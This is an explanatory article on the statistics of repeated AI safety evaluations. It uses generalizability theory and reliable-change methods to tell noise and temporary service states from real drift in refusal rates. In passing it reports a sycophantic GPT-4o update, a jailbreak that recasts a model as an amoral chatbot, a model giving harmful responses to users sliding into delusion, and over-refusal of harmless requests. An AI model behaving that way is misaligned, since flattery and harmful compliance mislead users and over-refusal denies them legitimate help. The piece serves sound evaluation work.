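# Separating occasion variance from true behavior change in repeated AI safety evaluations

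## Why a safety score moves when a test is repeated

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of test questions or scenarios and a rule for scoring how the model responds. Developers and outside researchers use these evaluations to estimate how often a model refuses dangerous requests, flatters its users or gives harmful advice. They repeat the evaluations because companies retrain their models, change the software around them and sometimes replace a model without changing its name. The second score rarely matches the first. A change in the model may explain some of the difference, but the scores would usually differ even if the model had not changed. Psychologists and examiners had the same problem when testing people. Their main tool for it is generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

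A model might refuse 94% of the harmful requests in a test in March and 91% in June. If the test has 200 requests, the model complied with 12 of them in March and 18 in June. Somebody has to decide whether complying with six more harmful requests justifies holding back a release.

### How the score comes about

Each of the 200 requests is an *item*. The testers chose these 200 from all the harmful requests a person might type, and a different 200 would have given a different score. Suppose that before June they replace 30 items that have leaked onto the internet with 30 new ones. The new items happen to be harder, and the model refuses only 74% of them. It still refuses 94% of the other 170. The June score is then (170 × 0.94 + 30 × 0.74) / 200 = 0.91, even though the model has not changed.

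Testing software places each item in a prompt template, which includes instructions and perhaps a required answer format. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, a model can respond differently to different formats even when its random choices are switched off. A software update that rearranges the template can therefore change the score.

A *run* is one fresh answer to one item under fixed settings. Chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so one run can end in a refusal and the next in compliance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28%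 of the prompts. A plain rerun would change fewer labels, because that figure counts any change across the 20 combinations and Larsen varied the temperature on purpose. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs in which the models always picked the most likely next word. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts still flipped, though the flips nearly cancelled out in the average.

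Random variation in a model's responses to individual items does not always cancel out across a test. If a model always refuses 176 of 200 items and complies with the other 24 half the time, its long-run score is 94%. If the unchanged model takes the test twice, its two scores will differ by three points or more about one time in nine.

A *judge* labels each answer safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" or, very often, another language model. Suppose the March judge was perfect, but by June the testers had switched to a cheaper one that mistakes 4% of refusals for compliance and 10% of compliant answers for refusals. A model that refuses 94% of the requests in both months would score 94% in March and 0.94 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.908, or about 91%, in June.

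The last step is to average the results, which requires the testers to decide things like whether a partial answer counts as a refusal and how to count a request that timed out. If they decide differently in June, the score can move even though every answer is the same.

An *occasion* is the date or session on which a test is run. March and June are two occasions, and between them the provider may have changed its hardware, its content filters or the hidden instructions it places before every conversation.

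### Chance, a passing state or a lasting change

The drop from 94% to 91% may come from randomness in the model's answers, or from the testers using different items, another template or another judge. The choice of judge is deliberate, but its effect on the score, like that of chance, does not reflect a change in the model's behavior.

The service may also have really behaved differently in June, but only temporarily. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025, with the impact growing in the last week. The bug could have affected an evaluation on September 1, but not one two weeks later. *Occasion variance* is this kind of variation between occasions, beyond what chance in the runs explains.

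The remaining possibility is that the model's behavior has changed and will stay changed until somebody intervenes, for instance because retraining made it more compliant. This is *drift*, whether the change happens gradually or all at once.

Chance and passing states both call for more measurement, but of different kinds. To reduce the effect of chance, testers can repeat the runs on the same day and average them, or have the June judge relabel the stored March answers, which takes little effort. Neither method helps with a passing state. Fifty more runs on a bad afternoon in June give a very precise score for that afternoon, but testers have to test again on other days to find out whether the problem has gone. A provider should still repair a temporary fault, because it affects real users, but retraining the model would be the wrong repair. Once there is good enough evidence of drift, the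 provider should roll the model back, retrain it, add a filter or warn users, because further measurement leaves people exposed for longer.

When a developer mistakes chance variation in a score for drift, engineers look for a cause that does not exist and a sound release is delayed. If the developer responds by training the model to refuse more, the model may start refusing harmless requests.

The opposite mistake is to miss a regression, and large developers have described several such cases. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was strongly sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations before the release "generally looked good", as did trials with a small number of users. In the same account, it wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company first patched the model's standing instructions,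 then withdrew the update.

A 2026 case from coding rather than safety shows how a regression can get through testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's programming tool to three separate changes. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. One of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing with no regression in the evaluations Anthropic chose to run. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and removed the instruction four days after shipping it. A tester who dismisses every small drop as noise would have missed this regression, but one who acts on every small drop will constantly raise false alarms. With a fixed amount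 of data, reducing either kind of error increases the other.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known dispute over a difference of this kind began in July 2023, when *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so it was clear that the models had been updated. The dispute was over what the update had done to their behavior.

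Most of the attention went to a test in which the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts that the March version was right on 97.6% of them and the June version on 2.4%, which soon led to headlines that ChatGPT was getting stupider. GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune (2023) described these percentages as the share of times the models were right about a single number, 17077, but the researchers had used 500 different numbers. Repeated runs on one number would measure how steady a model is on that number, while a test of 500 measures how it does across many.

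All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and repeated the test on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes, fell in the same range as the original numbers, and had no prime factor below 30, so the last digit would not reveal the answer. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. In most cases neither model did the divisions needed to check. On this account, GPT-4 lost no ability between March and June, and its score collapsed because its default answer switched to "composite" on a test where every number was prime.

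Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composites in a later version of the paper, bringing the total to 1,000 numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on this set fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on an evenly split test, so the June figure is about what Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts. The March figure is harder to explain, because a model that always answered "prime" would also have scored about 50%. The choice of composites probably explains part of the higher March score. The paper's examples include 4323, which Narayanan and Kapoor's rule would have excluded because it is divisible by 3, and numbers with such small factors are easier to recognize as composite, though GPT-4's March version still got 4323 wrong. The March and June versions were 95 points apart on the original set and 33 points apart on the expanded one.

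Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between capability, meaning what a model can do, and behavior, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the inexpensive and frequent training that follows the main training, can change behavior a great deal while capability stays the same. This was a convincing reply to the headlines, but it is less reassuring about safety, where tests usually measure behavior. If a model could always explain how to make a weapon but has only now begun to do so when asked, it has become less safe without becoming more capable. The flaw in the test items also applies to safety evaluations. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests, much as a model that always answered "prime" got nearly full marks on a test of 500 primes.

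The same paper also reported a less-noticed safety test. The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2% and then 8%. They also put the questions inside a popular jailbreak, a text that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, and GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%. The large drops with both wordings are good evidence that GPT-4 had become more guarded. The evidence of a change in GPT-3.5 is much weaker, because its rise amounts to six questions and its rate under the jailbreak fell slightly, from 100% to 96%.

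The paper reports no rerun of the sensitive questions, so it doesn't directly show how many of those six questions could be chance. It does report one for a survey of 1,506 multiple-choice opinion questions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs, so chance can explain only a small part of the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls the 2.8% and 7.0% figures the closest published counterpart of a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. It likens the test to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading for the same object twice. Both figures come from one model on one survey, so they are only a loose guide to refusals. If 7% of the answers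 to 100 sensitive questions flipped, nearly all in the same direction, that would account for GPT-3.5's six questions but not GPT-4's sixteen.

Nobody can now repeat the comparison through OpenAI's ordinary service. OpenAI shut down both GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum, and the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026, according to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*. Even GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's published schedule. The study remains useful for its method, especially the rerun, which cost little and which few later studies have copied.

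*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to a simulated user who slides into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, putting 14 opening prompts to GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the chat website and the API. It compared the API results, from early October 2025, with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had used the same prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, under the same model name, it showed roughly ten times as much helpful behavior as harmful behavior. Different teams ran the two tests, which might have shifted the results, but a difference in procedure should also have moved GPT-4o's score, which stayed about the same. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a reversal of that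 size either. Two test dates are not enough to determine whether OpenAI had changed the model permanently or whether one of the tests coincided with a temporary state of the service.

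## Dividing the variance of a score into its sources

Testers cannot tell from two scores alone how much of the difference comes from chance, a passing state of the service, or a lasting change. They need repeated measurements in which they vary some conditions and hold others constant. Generalizability theory covers how to plan these measurements and do the calculations. It uses variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean, because the variances of independent sources add up, unlike their standard deviations.

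In classical test theory, the older approach to educational testing, a score is a true score plus a single error term that combines every source of error. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam wanted to separate those sources. They had largely completed the basic theory in technical reports by 1961, according to Robert Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, and they turned the reports into three journal articles. One of these, *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965), extended the theory to scores that depend on two separate aspects of the measuring procedure. Their 1972 book with Harinder Nanda, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, is the classic treatment but is hard for beginners. Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb's 1991 primer is shorter and easier, and Brennan's 2001 textbook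 covers the mathematics in more detail.

### Facets and universe scores

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with an invented example. An investigator wants to measure how well students write, so each student writes essays on several topics, and several judges grade every essay. The students are the *object of measurement*, because the scores are meant to tell them apart. Topics and judges are *facets*, conditions that could have been different. In a safety evaluation that compares several models, the models correspond to the students and the test items to the topics.

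Smith has to decide which topics and judges she would accept. She might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English, while another investigator might accept only high school teachers. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one she made. A student's *universe score* is the average grade the student would get over all the topics and judges that Smith accepts. Nobody can observe it directly, because she can only use a sample of those topics and judges.

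Smith's design is *crossed*, meaning that every judge grades every student's essay on every topic. One grade is then the sum of an overall mean and seven effects:

grade = mean + student + topic + judge + student×topic + student×judge + topic×judge + remainder

The student×topic effect arises because some students write better about sport and others write better about politics. Similarly, one AI model may refuse every question about weapons but give risky medical advice, while another is careless about weapons and strict about medicine. The remainder contains the three-way interaction and all the variation that Smith did not plan for. Each effect has a *variance component*, the variance it contributes to a single grade. A G-study estimates these components, and a D-study uses them to project how precise an average over a different number of topics and judges would be.

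The projection rule is simple. Smith divides every component that involves topics by the number of topics, every component that involves judges by the number of judges, and those that involve both by the product. Brennan's invented components give these results:

| Source | One topic, one judge | Average of three topics and two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Students (p) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Topics (t) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
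| Judges (j) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Student×topic (pt) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student×judge (pj) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Topic×judge (tj) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remainder (ptj) | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In a *nested* design, each topic has its own judges. Smith could not then tell whether low grades on one topic came from a judge who is strict in general or only about that topic, because the two components merge into one. The nested design is slightly more precise here because three topics with two judges each involve six judges instead of two. But a crossed G-study is more useful for planning because Smith can project both crossed and nested designs from it. Testers who use one judge in March and another in June have nested judges within occasions, perhaps unintentionally, and cannot tell from their data whether the judge was stricter or the model changed.

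### Error for rankings and error for thresholds

How much error a score contains depends on its use. If Smith only wants to rank the students, a hard topic does no harm, because it lowers everybody's grade equally. Only the components that involve students along with something else can change the ranking. With nt topics and nj judges, their sum is the *relative error* variance:

σ²δ = σ²pt/nt + σ²pj/nj + σ²ptj/(nt·nj)

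For three topics and two judges this comes to 0.09. If Smith wants to know whether a student reaches a fixed standard, hard topics and strict judges matter too, and she needs the *absolute error* variance:

σ²Δ = σ²δ + σ²t/nt + σ²j/nj + σ²tj/(nt·nj)

The absolute error variance is 0.12. The square root of an error variance is the *standard error of measurement*, the typical distance between an observed score and the universe score. It is 0.30 for rankings and 0.35 for comparisons with a standard. Relative error matters to a company picking the most cautious of five models, provided that all five took the same test. A rule that a model must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests before release involves absolute error, because a model could pass on an unusually easy set of requests when it would fail on a typical one.

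Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variance that comes from real differences between the students:

generalizability coefficient Eρ² = σ²p / (σ²p + σ²δ) = 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74

dependability coefficient Φ = σ²p / (σ²p + σ²Δ) = 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68

Both formulas also depend on how much the students differ, so a low coefficient does not always mean imprecise scores. In one study in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993), schoolchildren did science experiments and the coefficient for a single task was only 0.04. The paper attributes this partly to large errors and partly to the fact that nearly all the children scored well. Similarly, if five AI models all refuse between 97% and 99% of the requests in a test, the test could measure each of them to within a percentage point and still have a low coefficient.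 Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) therefore recommends reporting the standard error as well as the coefficient. The standard error is more useful for following a single model over time.

### Fixed and random facets

Smith treats topics as a *random* facet because her three topics are a sample and she wants to draw conclusions about others like them. Brennan's module adds a second investigator, Sam Jones, who would use the same three topics if he repeated the test, so he treats topics as a *fixed* facet. A student who is good at these three topics is better at what Jones measures, so the student×topic variance of 0.05 counts as universe-score variance instead of error. His generalizability coefficient is 0.30 / 0.34 = 0.88, compared with Smith's 0.74.

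Both of them have the same data and the same total variance. Jones gets the higher figure because he makes a narrower claim, which doesn't cover how the students would do on other topics. At least one facet has to stay random, because a test that repeated every condition exactly would have no error by definition.

Deciding which facets are fixed can be hard. Huebner, Skar and Huang's *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* analyzes the grades that two judges gave 419 pieces of writing by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales, such as vocabulary and punctuation. If these scales cover everything that matters about a text, they are fixed. But second-language teachers might have chosen different scales, with more attention to grammar, and from their point of view the eight are a sample of the possible scales.

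The same question comes up when language models act as judges. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three language models, with four wordings of the grading instructions. The generalizability coefficient of the average rating was 0.93 when the models were treated as a random facet and 0.98 when they were treated as fixed. The higher figure applies only to the average rating from these three models, not to ratings from other models.

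Safety testers usually give a model the same items in March and June. If they report only that the model now refuses fewer of these 200 requests, they can treat the items as fixed. If they say the model has become less safe, they are generalizing to requests they did not test and should treat the items as random. The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers depended on this difference, since a result on 500 primes did not hold for numbers in general.

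### Estimating the components

The traditional way to estimate the components is to compare *mean squares*, a set of averages from the analysis of variance. Take several models that answer the same items once each. The mean square for models, MSp, is the variance of the models' average scores multiplied by the number of items, ni. Even if all the models had the same universe score, their averages would differ somewhat because of chance and because each model has trouble with different items. The mean square for what remains after removing the model and item averages, MSpi, estimates this background variation. As the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, subtracting it leaves the real differences between models:

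σ²p = (MSp − MSpi) / ni

Researchers estimate the other components in the same way. They write down what each mean square should equal on average, set these expressions equal to the observed values and solve for the components.

Many researchers now fit a mixed model instead, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). A mixed model is a regression in which every facet and interaction has its own random effect. The two approaches generally agree when no data are missing, and in Kishore's simulation their estimates were identical to three decimal places. Mixed models handle missing data better, such as answers that the software failed to read. Deleting 3% of the simulated ratings at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

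Neither method makes up for having too few levels of a facet. Kishore's estimate of how much the three models differed in severity was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An estimate of occasion variance from three dates would probably have an interval about as wide.

Subtracting one mean square from another can also give a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. This happened to Shavelson and colleagues with six of the fifteen components in their science study, including the ones for judges and tasks. They explained that a negative estimate can result from chance when the true value is close to zero, or from a model that does not fit the data. The averages in their study hardly differed, with means of 4.43 and 4.49 for the two tasks and 4.48 and 4.44 for the two judges. They followed the usual practice and set the negative estimates to zero. Mixed-model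 software similarly keeps components from falling below zero. In either case, an estimate of zero from a small study is weak evidence that the true component is zero.

### Following one model over time

In most applications, the occasion is a source of error. It doesn't matter to a school, for example, whether it tests its students on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. But when testers are looking for drift, the differences between occasions include the change they want to detect.

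The theory allows this switch because any set of conditions can be the object of measurement. Shavelson and colleagues analyzed a California science test once to compare students and once to compare schools. In the second analysis, differences between students at the same school counted as error and made up 22% of the variance, compared with 7% for differences between schools. For drift, the object of measurement is one model at several dates.

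Testers who give the same model the same items on several occasions, with several runs each time, can write the result of a single run as

score = mean + item + occasion + item×occasion + run

The score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. The item effect reflects the model refusing some requests more readily than others. The occasion effect shifts the scores of all items on one date together, and the item×occasion effect shifts the score of a particular item on a particular date. The run effect is the chance variation between fresh answers to the same item on the same date. The variance components of these four effects are, in order, σ²i, σ²o, σ²io and σ²e.

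The overall score on an occasion is the average over ni items and nr runs per item. Averaging does different things to the four effects:

- The items are the same every time, so the average item effect is a constant. It raises or lowers all the occasion scores equally and adds nothing to the variance between them.
- The occasion effect is the same for every answer given that day. Averaging does not reduce it, and it contributes the whole of σ²o.
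- The item×occasion effects differ from item to item, so averaging over the items reduces their variance to σ²io/ni.
- The run effects differ for every answer, so their variance falls to σ²e/(ni·nr).

If the effects are independent, the variance between occasion scores is the sum:

Var(occasion mean, fixed items) = σ²o + σ²io/ni + σ²e/(ni·nr)

If the testers drew new items each time, the item effects would no longer cancel, and they would have to add σ²i/ni.

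An invented case, which later sections will use again, shows how large these terms can be. A test has 200 items, and the components are σ²o = 0.0001, σ²io = 0.004 and σ²e = 0.05. The first figure means that an entire day's results typically shift by one percentage point (the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01). With one run per item, the variance of an occasion score is

0.0001 + 0.004/200 + 0.05/200 = 0.0001 + 0.00002 + 0.00025 = 0.00037

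The square root is 0.019, so scores from different days have a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points even without any lasting change in the model. Random variation between runs accounts for about two thirds of the variance. The testers could reduce that part by repeating the runs, but no number of runs on the same day would bring the standard deviation below 1.1 points.

#### Why one run per item is not enough

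Suppose the model refuses an item in March and complies in June. It may comply with that request half the time on any day, in which case the reversal is chance. Or it may have refused every time in March and complied every time in June. With one run per occasion, the two cases look the same in the data, so the testers can estimate only the sum of σ²io and σ²e, here 0.054. They can still estimate σ²o if they kept the result for every item, but not if they kept only the overall percentages.

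Two runs per occasion are enough to separate the sum, because two answers to the same item on the same day can differ only by chance. The average variance within these pairs estimates σ²e. For the invented test with two runs, the three mean squares should on average be

- MSe = σ²e = 0.05
- MSio = σ²e + nr·σ²io = 0.05 + 2 × 0.004 = 0.058
- MSo = σ²e + nr·σ²io + ni·nr·σ²o = 0.058 + 400 × 0.0001 = 0.098

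The testers then get σ²io from (MSio − MSe)/nr and σ²o from (MSo − MSio)/(ni·nr). Separating σ²io from σ²e is useful because extra runs average out only σ²e. The overall score may also stay the same while σ²io grows, for example if a model starts complying with questions about poisons but refuses more questions about fraud.

The estimate of σ²o is the least certain of the three because it is based on only a few occasions. It would be negative about one time in five with ten occasions, and nearly half the time with three, even though the true value is 0.0001.

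#### Why some of the occasions must be free of change

Adding more runs and dates does not separate occasion variance from drift. If the provider retrained the model between March and June, the mean square for occasions includes both the effect of the retraining and ordinary day-to-day variation, and the formula for σ²o does not distinguish them.

In the invented test, suppose that the refusal rate drops permanently by three points after the fifth of ten occasions. The drop adds 0.00025 to the expected estimate of σ²o, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.00035. Testers who took the larger figure for ordinary variation would calculate a standard deviation of 2.5 points between days instead of 1.9. The drop would look unremarkable because they had counted it as noise.

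To avoid this, they need to test the model on several occasions during a period when they have good reason to think it did not change. They can then estimate σ²o from these occasions and compare it with a later difference. In educational research, Brennan (2000) similarly notes that students' work should ideally change very little between occasions if no teaching took place in between. Unlike a school, which knows when it taught its students, users of a commercial AI service often do not know when the provider changed the model. They can instead test an open model that they run themselves, though its day-to-day variation may differ from that of a commercial service. They can also run several sessions within a few days, since a lasting change is less likely in a short period.

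### Hidden facets

If every measurement in a study shares one task, one judge or one date, the effects of that shared condition merge with other components, and researchers may attribute them to the wrong source. Brennan calls such a condition hidden and fixed.

In the California science test, agreement between judges would have overstated the reliability of the scores. Two judges' scores for the same task would have had a correlation of about 0.84 by Brennan's formula, but the generalizability coefficient for a single task and a single judge was only 0.32, because students who did well on one task often did poorly on another. The correlation is so high because both judges see the same task, so the student×task variance counts as a real difference between students. Kishore's simulation has the same pattern with language models as judges. Repeated runs with one model and one set of instructions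 agreed at about 0.93, while the coefficient fell to 0.74 once instructions and models counted as sources of error.

Occasions are an especially easy facet to overlook because most studies take place on only one. Shavelson and colleagues analyzed science experiments in which about 50 students did two tasks, one on the absorbency of paper towels and one on the behavior of sow bugs. On a single occasion, the student×task interaction accounted for 82% of the variance. A student's score seemed to depend mostly on which task they got, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that a reliable test would need about 23 tasks.

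A smaller group of 26 students did both tasks in May and again in October. When the analysis included both occasions, the student×task interaction accounted for only 32% of the variance. Another 59% came from the student×task×occasion interaction. For example, a student might do well with the paper towels in May and badly in October, and the reverse with the bugs. A study with only one occasion cannot separate the two interactions, so their sum appears as an effect of the task. The paper included both sets of results but still concluded that the choice of tasks was the main source of error.

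Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel objected to that reading in 1997. After a new analysis, Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999), in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, agreed that both interactions contributed to the large differences between tasks. The remedy originally suggested, choosing tasks from more uniform groups, would therefore reduce the student×task variance but would not make a student's performance on a given task steadier from one date to the next.

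The 59% is a rough figure because it comes from 26 students and two tasks. Some students may also have learned or forgotten material over the five months, so part of what the analysis counts as error may be real change. Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000), in *The Dependability and Interchangeability of Assessment Methods in Science*, found a similar problem when they tested eighth-grade students on electric circuits twice, about a month apart. When they included the occasion as a facet, their estimates of dependability fell and their view of the main sources of error changed.

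For AI models, the amount of occasion variance that a one-day study misses depends on the service. In the invented test, complete reruns on the same afternoon would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and testers might expect the same variation in June. The true figure for scores from different days is 1.9, which is close to 1.6 only because σ²o is small. If testers run each of five models on a single day, a model whose score was lowered by the day's conditions appears to be a worse model, and if they test one model once in March and once in June, the same effect looks like drift.

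Unlike the results of the invented test, the students' overall results across tasks were fairly steady from one occasion to the next, Brennan reports, although their results on individual tasks were not. Adding tasks therefore helped to average out the variation. A commercial AI service may behave differently, because a change in the hidden instructions or the content filter can affect many answers at once. That variation belongs to σ²o, and adding items does not reduce it.

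Brennan also distinguishes between the date a student does a task and the date a judge grades it. If testers collect answers in June and have a model label them the same day, both dates differ from those of the March answers, unless the testers also relabel the stored March answers in June.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Smith's judges gave grades on a scale, but most safety items have only two outcomes. If the model refuses an item with probability P, the variance between runs is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time, 0.09 at 90%, about 0.01 at 99% and zero when it always refuses. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter shows that σ²e is the average of this variance over all items.

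A few uncertain items can therefore produce most of the run noise. The value of 0.05 in the invented test could come from 40 items that the model refuses half the time and 160 on which it always gives the same kind of answer. If it always refuses those 160, its overall score is 90%.

The overall score also limits the sum of the variance components, because the total variance of a yes/no outcome with average p is p(1 − p). At 90% the total is 0.09. At 99% it is 0.0099, so the run component cannot be 0.05. Testers should therefore not borrow variance components from a test with a very different refusal rate. Even within a single series of tests, if a model's score falls from 99% to 91%, its answers will usually vary more from run to run after the drop, and a standard error from the earlier period will be too small.

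When refusal rates are near 0% or 100%, even a uniform change looks uneven in percentages. Statisticians often describe a probability P by its log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), which has no upper or lower limit. Suppose an update lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.5 for every item. An item that the model refused 50% of the time falls to 38%, one at 95% falls to 92%, and one at 99% falls only to 98.4%. These unequal drops look like an item×occasion interaction, although the update affected all the items equally on the log-odds scale. A mixed logistic model avoids the problem by estimating the effects in log-odds. The results are harder to read, however, and testers have to convert them back if their release rule is a percentage.

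If a model refuses every item in every run, all the estimated variance components are zero. The model may be very stable, or the items may be too easy to reveal a change. The model could have become much more inclined to comply without yet complying on any of them. To tell which, testers would need harder items that the model refuses only some of the time.

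## Deciding whether two scores really differ

The standard error of measurement describes the error in one score. A March score and a June score both contain error, so the difference between them is less certain than either score. Sports scientists and clinical psychologists have standard methods for judging such differences, because they often have to decide whether a single athlete or patient has changed between two tests.

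### The smallest change that stands out from noise

Suppose several AI models take the same safety test twice within a few days, and nobody changes them in between. The *retest correlation*, r, shows how closely the second scores follow the first. It is close to 1 when the models keep their relative positions and close to 0 when noise swamps the differences between them. Testers can calculate the standard error of measurement (SEM) from r and the standard deviation (SD) of the models' scores:

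SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

If the SD is 8 points and r is 0.90, the SEM is 8 × √0.10 = 2.5 points. A difference between two scores contains two errors of this size. If they are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is √2 × SEM, or 3.6 points. For an unchanged model, 95% of differences should fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which gives the *minimum detectable change*:

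1.96 × √2 × SEM = 7.0 points

The √2 is easy to forget. Weir (2005), in *Quantifying Test-Retest Reliability Using the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient and the SEM*, criticizes the practice of checking whether the second score falls outside the 95% interval around the first, which omits it. Here that interval is 5.0 points on either side, and an unchanged model's second score would fall outside it about one time in six. According to the *Reliable change criterion calculator*, the original 1984 formula for measuring change in psychotherapy patients also omitted the √2, and other researchers corrected it in 1986.

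In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) present the corrected version, the *reliable change index*. It divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error of the difference, √2 × SEM, and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable. In their hypothetical example, a patient improves from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with an SD of 7.5 and a retest reliability of 0.80. The SEM is 3.35 and the standard error of the difference is 4.74, so the index is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16 and the improvement is unlikely to be measurement error. They also require the patient's final score to cross a cutoff towards normal functioning. A safety release rule needs both checks too, because a model that goes from 95.5% to 94.5% has crossed a 95% threshold, but the one-point difference may well be noise.

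In the invented 200-item test from the previous section, scores from different days had a standard deviation of 1.9 points with no lasting change in the model. The minimum detectable change is therefore 5.3 points. A drop from 94% to 91% has an index of −1.1, so two scores alone do not distinguish it from ordinary variation. Testers who took the SEM from reruns on a single afternoon would get a minimum detectable change of 4.6 points, which is too low because it leaves out the variation between days.

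A true change of exactly 5.3 points would go undetected about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which is 7.6 points for the invented test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the same multiple.

Some researchers think the 95% standard is too strict for practical decisions. Hopkins (2000), in *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science*, describes a running test with a minimum detectable change of 7%. If improvement and decline were equally likely beforehand, the odds are about five to one that a runner whose result improves by 3.5% has really got faster, and Hopkins thinks a coach should act on that. A safety team that responded to every drop of at least half the minimum detectable change would respond to an unchanged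 model about one time in six. That false alarm rate is acceptable for rerunning the evaluation but not for withdrawing the model.

### What a reliability coefficient leaves out

Like the generalizability coefficient, r depends on how much the compared models differ. Hopkins writes the relationship as

r = 1 − (SEM/SD)²

If the same test, with the same SEM of 2.5 points, is given to models whose scores have an SD of only 3 points, r falls to about 0.29 because the models are harder to tell apart. The test is as precise as before, so the minimum detectable change is still 7.0 points.

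Weir uses two invented sets of squat lifts by eight athletes on two days to show that the reliability coefficient depends on how much the subjects differ from one another. The changes between days are identical in both sets, and the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 7.6 kg in each. But the athletes in one set vary much more in strength, and the reliability coefficient is 0.95 for that set and about 0.55 for the other. A high coefficient in a model evaluation may only mean that the evaluation included both very good and very bad models, so the SEM is the figure to use for drift.

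The coefficient Weir uses is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the athletes or models. It has several versions, and the main choice is between consistency and agreement. With n models tested on k occasions, and mean squares for models (MSm), occasions (MSo) and the remainder (MSe), the versions for a single score are

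ICC for consistency = (MSm − MSe) / (MSm + (k − 1)·MSe)

ICC for agreement = (MSm − MSe) / (MSm + (k − 1)·MSe + k·(MSo − MSe)/n)

The extra term in the second formula counts a shift shared by all the models as error. The two versions correspond to the generalizability and dependability coefficients of the previous section, with occasions as the only facet. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses both to compare language-model judges with human judges. Consistency shows whether they agree on which responses are better, and agreement shows whether they also give similar scores.

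Neither version detects drift well. In Weir's third data set, every athlete lifts between 10 and 19 kg more on the second day. The consistency coefficient is 0.996 by the formula (Weir prints 0.998), because the athletes keep almost the same order and spacing. The agreement coefficient is still 0.90, because the differences between athletes are much larger than the shift. If five AI models all became five points less safe between March and June, their retest correlation would be 1. Testers have to check the change in the average score separately.

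The SEM also depends on whether a shift shared by everyone counts as error. Hopkins recommends dividing the standard deviation of the individual changes by √2, which leaves the shift out. For Weir's third data set, this gives an SEM of 2.2 kg and a minimum detectable change of 6.0 kg, so all eight athletes count as changed. If the shift is included as error, the SEM is 11.1 kg and none of them do. The shift should be included if it came from the measurement rather than from a real change in strength or safety, as when a gym changes its weights or a new judge lowers the scores of five AI models.

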